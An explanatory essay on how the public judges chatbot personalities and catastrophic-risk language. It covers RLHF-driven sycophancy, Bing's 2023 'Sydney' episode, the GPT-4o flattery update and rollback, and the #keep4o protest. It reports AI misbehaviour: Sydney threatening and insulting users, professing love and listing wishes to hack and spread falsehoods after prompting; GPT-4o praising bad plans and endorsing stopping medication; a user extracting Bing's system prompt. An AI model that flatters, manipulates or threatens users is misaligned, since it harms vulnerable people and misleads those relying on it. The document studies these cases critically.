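# How the public forms impressions of AI models' personality and of catastrophic-risk language

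## What people react to when they judge an AI model

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are statistical systems that have learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. A company releases each model under its own name and version, and one chatbot may run several models in succession. Users tend to talk about these models the way they talk about people they know. They may call one model warm and another smug, or say that last month's was better company. Such traits make up a model's perceived character, whether or not measurement confirms them.

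The public also has opinions about whether AI is dangerous. Some words for that danger, such as "doomer" (a critic's label for someone who expects AI to end in disaster) and "p(doom)" (a person's own estimate of the odds), started in small online communities. People can form impressions of a chatbot's character and danger from a single evening's reading, as they did in February 2023, when the New York Times printed a chatbot's declaration of love to one of its columnists. To judge whether such impressions are accurate, people need a rough idea of where a chatbot's manner comes from.

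### Where the manner comes from

A chatbot's personality begins with pretraining, rather than with developers writing it line by line. In pretraining, a model receives the opening of a document and learns to predict what comes next. Predicting a novel or a forum argument well requires some representation of the people in it, including their aims and how they talk, so a pretrained model can continue text in the voices of many characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls these characters personas. To get an assistant from such a model, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's lines.

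Post-training then refines that one character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent the Assistant internally, lists the usual methods: curated example conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution. Its article *The persona selection model*, a short version of the theory for general readers, presents the constitution as a step towards better role models for AI than HAL 9000 or the Terminator.

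Post-training can also change traits unintentionally. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, it also began to produce statements about harming people. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a malicious character might supply insecure code unasked, so the training strengthens malice in general. The side effect goes away if the prompt includes an explicit request for insecure code, which fits their explanation well. They are unsure how completely it accounts for model behaviour.

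RLHF is where a taste for flattery can get in. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate "reward model" learns to score answers so that the scores reproduce those choices. In the common Bradley–Terry form, with r for the score,

P(answer A beats answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a half-point lead gives 62. Developers then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does when a user's message signals a false belief. Let p be the share of answers that endorse the belief before training, and β the strength of the training. For small β their result comes to

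change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score of endorsing answers − average score of correcting answers).

Suppose 30 per cent of answers endorse the belief, β is 0.2 and endorsing answers score half a point higher. The share then rises by about two percentage points. If only one answer in a hundred endorsed the belief to begin with, the rise is a tenth of a point, so a model that holds to the right answer whatever the user thinks has little to amplify. If correcting answers score higher, the same training makes the model less inclined to flatter. (With stronger training, a few answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction.)

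Raters prefer agreement only slightly, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). The team, at Meta, ran an automated grader over three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent; the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and the model should have agreed. This weakens the simple explanation that human raters teach models to flatter, though by the formula above, even a small preference for endorsing false beliefs can grow under training.

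Developers can change a chatbot's manner without any training. Most products put a system prompt, instructions that the user does not normally see, before the conversation. Some add a profile of the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

All of this runs on the company's own computers, so the company can swap the model, retrain it, edit the system prompt or lower the limit on conversation length overnight, while the user opens the same page under the same name. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which users noticed because the model flattered them more, was one such change. Someone who feels that a chatbot has suddenly become a different person may be right that it changed but have no way to find out which part did.

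### Flattery, and the habit of seeing a mind

Researchers call the tendency to flatter sycophancy, but they have not settled on one definition. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces a popular definition, answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, to Sharma and colleagues. That covers a model that accepts a user's wrong arithmetic, but not obviously one that gushes over a weak poem, since the praise contradicts no fact. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) drops the requirement of factual error and instead sets three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the answer shifts towards that cue, and the shift compromises independent judgement or needed correction. Warmth and supportive language alone do not qualify. In what follows, sycophancy means a tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than accuracy or good advice warrants.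 Users mostly notice tone first, and a kind, honest answer can have the same tone as a flattering one.

Anthropomorphism is the habit of describing or treating a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. Small cues can trigger it. In Heider and Simmel's experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move on a screen described a scene of pursuit, conflict and fear. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that fluent text is a far stronger trigger, because until recently only people produced it. The tendency to read understanding or empathy into a program on thin evidence is called the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot. It may persist even when people know they are dealing with a computer.

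Researchers disagree somewhat over how far the habit misleads. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant's personality, much as readers discuss the motives of a character in a story, because it helps predict the model's output. Freire and colleagues want descriptions limited to demonstrated capacities. The two positions are closer than they look, because some descriptions of personality are testable predictions about behavior. Anyone can check a model's answers to see whether it tends to be servile, but a transcript cannot settle whether it is lonely, which is a claim about experience.

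### Sydney, February 2023

The Bing episode had nearly all the features of later cases, though the model behind it is long out of date. In early February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Within days Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got it to return what appeared to be its system prompt, with a list of rules and the internal codename Sydney, and posted a screenshot. When he later asked Bing what it knew about him, it described him as a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*.

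Screenshots like his led Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, to try the chatbot on the night of Valentine's Day. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that the conversation lasted about two hours and ran to some 10,000 words. He asked whether Bing had a "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a person. Pringle (2023) summarises what followed in *‘I want to be alive 😈’*. Bing listed wishes to be free, powerful and alive, then destructive acts such as hacking websites and spreading false content. Later it called itself Sydney, said it loved Roose and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. When he tried to change the subject to buying a rake, Bing gave sensible advice on rakes and then returned to the subject of love.

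The Times published the transcript and put the story on its front page. Other reporters had similar experiences. The chatbot insulted Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press repeatedly and ended by comparing him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. He told NPR, in a story carried by GBH (2023), that he knew the chatbot could not think or feel, but that the exchange still deeply unsettled him.

Microsoft blamed long conversations, saying in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* that sessions of 15 or more questions could push Bing away from "our designed tone". That explanation fits Roose's two-hour conversation better than von Hagen's question about himself. To address the problem, the company announced a cap of five exchanges per session and 50 per day in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings. Microsoft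 soon raised the session cap to six exchanges and then eight. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* lists the move to eight among small changes the company made without a press release or blog post.

Readers came to see Sydney as a character. Some concluded that it was sentient, according to a Washington Post story that ran in The Day as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Readers also became afraid. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that Sydney was "a warning shot" and the type of system he expected to become "existentially dangerous". Von Hagen did not feel at risk himself, since Bing could do so little in the world, but he worried about what would come after it.

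The transcript supports some of this. Roose had asked for a dark side, and a model that can continue any story will tend to supply one. Marks and colleagues describe a later example in which they started a Claude model's answer with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in making paperclips as the goal. This is a stock motive in stories of AI takeover, and the model's training was very unlikely to have encouraged it. So the "shadow self" passage is poor evidence of what Bing would do unasked. The declarations of love are stronger evidence, because Roose did not request them and could not stop them. Several largely unconnected users also met with hostility. It was fair to call the product "unstable", but nothing in the text could show that it was "sentient".

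### Existential and catastrophic

Leahy's word "existentially" comes from a technical vocabulary whose terms have spread faster than their definitions. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, so everyone could survive an existential catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that may fall short of extinction.

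Writers often use "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found examples on both sides of the debate. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of the danger, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in one article. Aidan Gomez, who thinks the worry is excessive, does not distinguish "existential threats" from "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Swoboda and colleagues propose keeping "existential" mainly for extinction, since most of the argument is about that. This is simple, but it leaves out futures in which people survive under permanent oppression, and readers of a headline will not know which sense the writer meant.

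### What posts, surveys and experiments can show

Nearly everything the public learned about Sydney came from conversations that people chose to publish. Such posts appear quickly and preserve the exact words that upset someone. They show who complains and what about, but not how many people have the same experience, because hardly anyone posts a dull exchange. Some complaints also get less attention than others. In November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, reported on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an earlier version of Sydney in India. The complaint drew wide notice only after the uproar the following February, when a data specialist came across it.

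Outsiders also struggle to check posts about a chatbot's behavior. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried other people's prompts on Bing, but they never seemed to work. He wondered whether the chatbot was learning or Microsoft was updating it. Microsoft said that week that it had updated the service several times (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft's figures gave a more favourable picture than the posts did. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the disturbing cases were "a handful" among what had become a million tester previews, though this was his impression rather than a count. Only about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages. TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* reported that 71 per cent of users gave the AI answers a thumbs-up. All of this is compatible with Roose's transcript, since a thumbs-up for a search answer doesn't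 show what happens in the second hour of a conversation.

Surveys are the right tool for finding out how many people hold a view, because they put the same question to a whole sample. That sample may be a probability panel, drawn at random from the population, or an opt-in panel of volunteers, weighted to resemble it. The weakness of surveys is that the answers depend on the wording of the question. A poll about AI "catastrophe" and a poll about "extinction" measure different beliefs, even if newspapers report them under the same headline. Results can also depend on the setting, even when people are simply choosing the better of two answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters leaned towards the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against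 it. Voters on an open ranking site may pick what they personally like, while annotators in a study of values may understand the task differently.

Randomised experiments can establish cause. Researchers randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot or a blunt one or, in a framing experiment, to different wordings of the same warning. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the treatment. But the setting is artificial. Sessions are short, someone else picks the topic, and participants have no history with the chatbot. Tests on the models themselves involve the same trade-off. To measure the effect of user profiles, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave every model identical messages, written in advance around invented users, and graded a single reply to each. The comparison is clean, but a test of one reply would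 have missed most of the behaviour that disturbed Roose.

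## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and how users noticed flattery

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had released it in May 2024 and altered it several times since without changing its name. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out another update, and everyone had it by the end of Friday. There was no official changelog, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI promised better use of memory, stronger science and mathematics, and a more "intuitive" model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

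### Four days in April

Users shared examples of GPT-4o's flattery. On Reddit, someone pitched a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". GPT-4o called it genius and, according to the post's title, recommended putting $30,000 into it. The developer and blogger Simon Willison picked this as his favourite example (Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*). The writer Tim Urban pasted in some chapters of a manuscript and reported that he now felt like Mark Twain. Other examples were more serious. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which the model warmly encouraged a person who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". One Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication, with the words "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI declined to comment on that case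 when the BBC asked (Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*).

Some of these people were deliberately testing whether the chatbot would praise a bad idea, which is a fair way to test for flattery. A chatbot asked for its opinion of a hopeless business can criticize it, whereas Kevin Roose's request for a dark side invited Bing to invent one. The prompt for the stick business was also public, so anyone with access to the same version could try it.

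Altman acknowledged the flattery on the Friday of the release, writing "yeah it glazes too much" in a post that PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass kisser* (2025) reproduced. ("Glazing" is slang for heaping praise on someone.) By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it edited the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

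The stopgap edit to the system prompt started a lasting theory that a line in the old prompt had caused the flattery, which OpenAI later denied. Willison published the prompt from before and after the edit. The old version included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had just said that the original system message had unintended effects, so the line about vibes seemed to be the cause. Other observers reported that the line had been there for much longer.

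The rollback also left some of the sycophancy in place. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI replaced the April version, which staff called HH, with GG, a version from late March. GG was also sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had complained of "the last couple of" updates, and eWeek traced the problem to the 27 March update. Users were right that the model flattered them more, but the change had begun about a month before most of them complained, and part of it remained after the complaints died down.

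### What went wrong in training and review

OpenAI published two explanations of the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of 29 April, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison called this post "relatively thin". OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) three days later, and he compared it to a good engineering post-mortem.

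An update of this kind bundles many small changes, which OpenAI mostly tests separately before combining them. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals at once, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the result. The weight that each signal carries matters as much as the signal itself. In the simplest form,

total score = w₁ × (primary signal) + w₂ × (user feedback).

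As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the honest answer scores 0.7 points higher overall. If the primary signal has only 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

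According to OpenAI, the April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It published neither the weights nor a test that removed one change at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from teams inside the company, which examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

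Memory's role is less clear. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes it plausible that memory contributed. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* found that context from two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a model made four of five models more agreeable. A condensed user profile in memory had the largest effect, which is consistent with the effect of profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured using invented users.

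None of OpenAI's checks stopped the release:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of test prompts before any user sees it, "generally looked good", including those on behaviour. None of the evaluations that decide on a launch measured sycophancy.
- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each candidate model in what the company calls "vibe checks", thought that something was slightly off. Some worried mainly about tone and style.
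- A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, favoured the update.

OpenAI then released the update because its metrics were good, despite the unease of a few experienced people, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI said that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the employees' account makes the decision to launch look worse. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

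OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, to add sycophancy tests, to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the detail but objected that the company had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. The omission matters because the new tests can catch a flattering model only after training has produced one.

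### Why people liked it in tests and mocked it in use

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried HH before release preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, guessed that the update was like New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original in Coca-Cola's taste tests and then met a revolt from customers. She wrote that people comparing two answers side by side probably prefer the more flattering one, but find it too much when every answer flatters them.

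Piper said her post was a guess, and she offered no data. But it is consistent with OpenAI's remark that it had neglected how use changes over time. It also fits the account of that weekend in Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, which said that some early reviews were positive and that the model's praise was funny at first but very quickly became tiresome.

If people tire of flattery within days, as this theory holds, those in the A/B test should have started to return less often, but they returned more often. Perhaps the test was too short, or perhaps the people who complained were not the ones who had liked the update. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in twenty strongly disliked the new manner, the average in an A/B test would barely change, but 25 million people would have had a reason to complain online. Daily ratings from each user would help distinguish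 the two explanations, but OpenAI has not released any. Controlled experiments have since tested whether people like flattery at all.

Whichever explanation is right, the A/B test was a poor safeguard. Both the new reward and much of the test's evidence came from users' immediate reactions, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups was likely to do well on the test.

Mikhail Parakhin, who had led Bing's AI work at Microsoft, gave a different explanation on X that week. When his team first built a memory feature, it planned to let users read and edit the profiles the system kept on them. People took offence at entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF", he added. He admitted that his own profile had upset him too. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves*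 presented this as the origin of ChatGPT's flattery.

Parakhin's remarks are weak evidence about the April 2025 update. Willison (2025) labelled them as "talking about Bing", and Latent Space called it unclear how far Parakhin could speak for OpenAI, although he had worked closely with the company. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions hidden profiles. The story rests on one executive's memory of how users of another product reacted and his inference about why a later model flattered people. It could still explain something about raters in general, since people who dislike an unkind description of themselves will also give it a thumbs-down, whether or not it is accurate.

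Many users suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to flatter them so that they would stay longer. One made this argument in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside the company, and that the HH version scored well on it. This supports the claim that OpenAI chose a version partly because people came back to it, but doesn't show that OpenAI set out to make the model flatter users.

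### How Reddit users test for flattery

People went on discussing ChatGPT's flattery after the rollback. *AI Sycophancy* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined these discussions on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit community with 11.2 million members. Many people who complain of flattery never use the word "sycophancy", so the team built a list of search terms. They used software to extract phrases from 21 research papers and kept the 73 closest in meaning to "sycophancy". A search on 1 January 2026, limited to the second half of 2025, returned 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from 54,014 users. The researchers gave passages short descriptive labels (138 at first), grouped the labels into themes, and arranged the themes in three stages: observing, detecting and responding.

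Many users found ChatGPT's praise merely irritating, such as when it began a reply by congratulating them on a technical question. Others said its agreement did harm. One person with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT kept the anxiety going by providing illness statistics on request without asking why they wanted them. Some worried that people would become dependent on the chatbot or come to believe they were geniuses.

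Users had worked out ways to test chatbots for flattery. Some looked for stock phrases, such as an opening "Perfect" or a closing offer to do more. Others gave the chatbot something whose quality they already knew. A startup founder deliberately proposed ideas with bad business logic, and the chatbot supported them every time. People also gave the same prompt to several chatbots, and one user found that a rival rejected a work proposal outright after ChatGPT had approved it.

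In a further test, one user checked ChatGPT for inconsistency by writing in the voice of a hostile person berating someone. ChatGPT said this character had lashed out. When the user then claimed to be the character and insisted on having been calm, ChatGPT praised them as collected and sharp. This is a stronger check than comparing two products, since a harsher chatbot is not necessarily more accurate. If only the speaker's identity changes and the verdict reverses, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. A single reversal still proves little, because a model's answers vary between attempts and few people posting on Reddit repeat a test many times.

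The most common remedy was a custom instruction telling the model to act as a strict teacher and say what the user was overlooking. Some users learned to hide the answer they hoped for. One suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than asking whether they are an allergen because you felt ill after eating one. Another reported that instructions beginning with "Be" worked better than ones beginning with "You are". People also skipped the first paragraph of every answer, moved to Claude, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Several of these remedies match advice that Anthropic has published. The study records what people tried and what they thought of it, but did not test whether the remedies worked. At least one user found that nothing worked reliably on GPT-5.

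Users often explained the flattery with more confidence than the evidence allowed. Some blamed RLHF, some blamed people who like praise, and many saw a business decision. One user in this last group cited the old system prompt line about matching the user's vibe as proof of intent, months after OpenAI had ruled it out as the cause.

Noshin and colleagues also estimated how common each theme was, by counting posts and comments that contained words from lists they had assembled.

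| Theme | Estimated share of the discussion |
|---|---|
| Positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour | 9.96% |
| Serious concerns about sycophancy | 9.46% |
| Custom prompts or instructions to reduce it | 7.97% |
| Addiction | 1.4% |
| Loss of trust in the answers | 1.29% |
| Inflated self-image | 0.26% |
| RLHF as the cause | 0.05% |

The near tie between positive and negative feeling may partly reflect how the team measured it. They used a standard dictionary of emotional words, which can count "I would love it to stop praising me" as positive, and they call their figures estimates rather than true prevalence. Reddit's general mood towards chatbots is more critical. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, had a language model judge sentiment in 668,063 posts from 20 communities, and found 38 per cent negative and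 20 per cent positive. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast is a reason not to conclude that Reddit is evenly split over flattery.

It is unclear how many users valued validation, but they included people with trauma or low self-esteem and isolated people with nobody else to talk to. A mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling people in distress that getting this far was already an achievement. Another user credited ChatGPT with saving her life and her children's. She had first assumed it was just being agreeable, but when she told her therapist she suspected domestic violence, the therapist already had a plan ready.

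Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to eliminate sycophancy everywhere. But in the case of the therapist's plan, a chatbot that took the woman's suspicion seriously was not being sycophantic if the suspicion was sound. Some of what these users defend is probably warmth rather than sycophancy, and a model can stay warm without praising bad business plans.

### Who is missing from the Reddit discussions

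The collection starts in July 2025, so it contains no posts from the April weekend. It spans the release of GPT-5 in August and OpenAI's first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o, so it mixes complaints about different models. The search terms selected people who were already talking about flattery or something close to it, so the shares in the table apply only to that group and cannot show what fraction of ChatGPT's users noticed or minded flattery. The 54,014 people in the study are equal in number to roughly one in 15,000 of the about 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by late 2025.

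People who post on Reddit are also unrepresentative of the public. Noshin and colleagues describe Reddit's users as younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than average. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) add in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* that they skew male, white and educated. Their study of 137,154 posts from the same community found that the posts came from many people, not just a few heavy users. The median poster had posted once in three years, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters.

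Dai and colleagues point out that what people find worth posting also changes over time. Posts about programming with ChatGPT became rarer over the three years, quite possibly because it had become routine. Complaints about flattery could likewise fade because people had got used to it, even if the model still flattered them just as much.

The most serious gap concerns people who did not recognise the flattery and so had no reason to search for a prompt to stop it. In March 2025, weeks before the jokes, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a run of complimentary emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

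Some Reddit users did express such attachment, though mostly outside the complaints. Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional support from ChatGPT and attachment to it began to increase soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Their monitoring method, run on the old data as if in real time, would have raised an alert about therapy posts on 29 October 2024, six months before the rollback.

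To measure how often a chatbot flatters people, researchers need a sample of conversations rather than complaints, and companies hold most of the conversations. Anthropic published a rate for Claude in 2026, in a passage that Willison quotes. Using an automatic classifier, the company found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25 per cent when the subject was relationships and 38 per cent when it was spirituality.

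## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the #keep4o protest

After the rollback of April 2025, GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for three more months. On 7 August OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5, and withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from the ChatGPT app. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that OpenAI gave no notice period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from its menu, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing list of models, so GPT-5 came with software that automatically picked a model for each question. Developers could still use the older models through the API, the interface that connects other programs to the models.

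OpenAI seems not to have expected much grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast.

### The return of GPT-4o within days

Complaints filled r/ChatGPT almost at once. When Sam Altman and his colleagues took questions there the next day, one user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", as quoted in TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of loss. Some users had broken workflows, or suspected that the automatic selection was sending their questions to cheaper models. Others missed GPT-4o itself. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited it with helping them through anxiety and depression.

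A technical fault makes the first day's complaints about quality hard to interpret. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman said on 8 August that the automatic switcher had been out of order for much of launch day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". People who found GPT-5 stupid on launch day may have been right about the answers they got but wrong about the model.

Around midday Pacific time on Friday 8 August, Altman promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for paying Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it again. Free users did not get it back. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them (Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). He also called people's attachment to particular models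 "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

Advance notice might not have prevented the grief over GPT-4o. On 2 August, about 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, which the company had shut off two months after announcing their retirement. The event was partly theatre and included a mock resurrection ritual, but after GPT-5 launched, Platformer's writer thought it looked like a preview of the reaction to GPT-4o's withdrawal.

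### What people posted in August

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected the public English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. There were 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 40 per cent were replies, and more than a third of those went to Altman.

Two researchers read every post independently, compared notes and settled on ten codes, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to get more work done. Both then judged whether each code applied to each post, and a post could have several. They agreed on 94.9 per cent of these judgements. This figure overstates how reliable the coding was, because most codes are rare and two people who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance. Of two statistics that correct for chance, Gwet's AC1 averaged 0.93 and Cohen's kappa about 0.51. Lai relies on AC1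 because kappa falls sharply when a code is rare. For companionship, one of the common codes, kappa was a respectable 0.68.

Lai found two sources of resistance. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, learning its quirks and writing prompts to suit it, and one described the sudden loss as "a huge blow to business". Others had a parasocial attachment, a personal bond with something that does not return it as a person would. They often named the chatbot and tied its identity to the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", one wrote. If Rui exists only in GPT-4o, the user cannot move him to another company's product, which may be why few people wrote about switching and many put pressure on OpenAI.

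In the posts, 13 per cent expressed dependence on the model for work, 27 per cent expressed attachment, and 6.3 per cent expressed both. These shares are approximate. Lai's appendix lists "reverse tool perception", which means treating the model as more than a tool, as one of the attachment codes, but counts it in 489 posts and attachment as a whole in 402. The productivity code appears in only 55 posts. About 59 per cent of posts received none of the ten codes, so neither motive describes the typical post.

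Lai also asked why private disappointment turned into a campaign. Complaints about lost choice, such as "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", came up repeatedly. Lai used lists of words and phrases to grade how strongly each post described a loss of choice, from 0 for no mention to 3 for coercion ("forced", "dictated"). Lai used separate lists to flag the language of rights ("consent", "democracy") and of relationships ("grief", "soul").

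| Wording about loss of choice | Posts | Share using rights language | Share using relationship language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only a hint such as "suddenly changed" (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit, such as "no option" (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts in the lower two rows combined were about twice as likely as the rest to mention rights (ratio 2.05, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.42 to 2.97). They were hardly more likely to mention grief or friendship (1.12, interval 0.64 to 1.96). Lai connects this with reactance, the psychological theory that people push back hardest when someone openly takes a freedom away.

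The evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests. The whole difference comes from the 31 coercive posts, of which 16 mention rights. Ten accounts wrote 28 per cent of the collection, so a few persistent campaigners could have written those 16 posts, and the confidence interval does not account for this. The word lists also identified only about one in eight of the posts that the human readers judged to describe an explicit or coercive loss of choice. Lai meant to keep the lists separate, but the published examples overlap, with "removed without consent" counted as coercion and "consent" as rights.

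Lai treats the pattern as an association and calls the jump in talk of rights at coercive wording suggestive. People who said that OpenAI had forced the change on them tended to talk about rights, but someone who already saw the matter as one of rights would naturally choose the word "forced". The posts therefore cannot show that the loss of choice caused people's grief to become political.

### Japanese and English reactions

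A smaller study, *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), compared Japanese and English posts. It sorted 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90 per cent of them from X, each into one of six categories. Attachment was the main content of 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78 per cent) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38 per cent), an odds ratio of 5.9. English speakers posted more insults, jokes and criticism of the company.

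Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that people in Japan tend to see themselves through their relationships and people in Western countries as independent individuals. This is a conjecture, because the study measured only the language of each post. Part of the gap may also come from how the posts were classified. Naito and a GPT-5 model classified them separately, and Naito settled the disagreements. Ambiguous posts went to the category with the "stronger emotional nuance", which would raise the Japanese figure because posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese.

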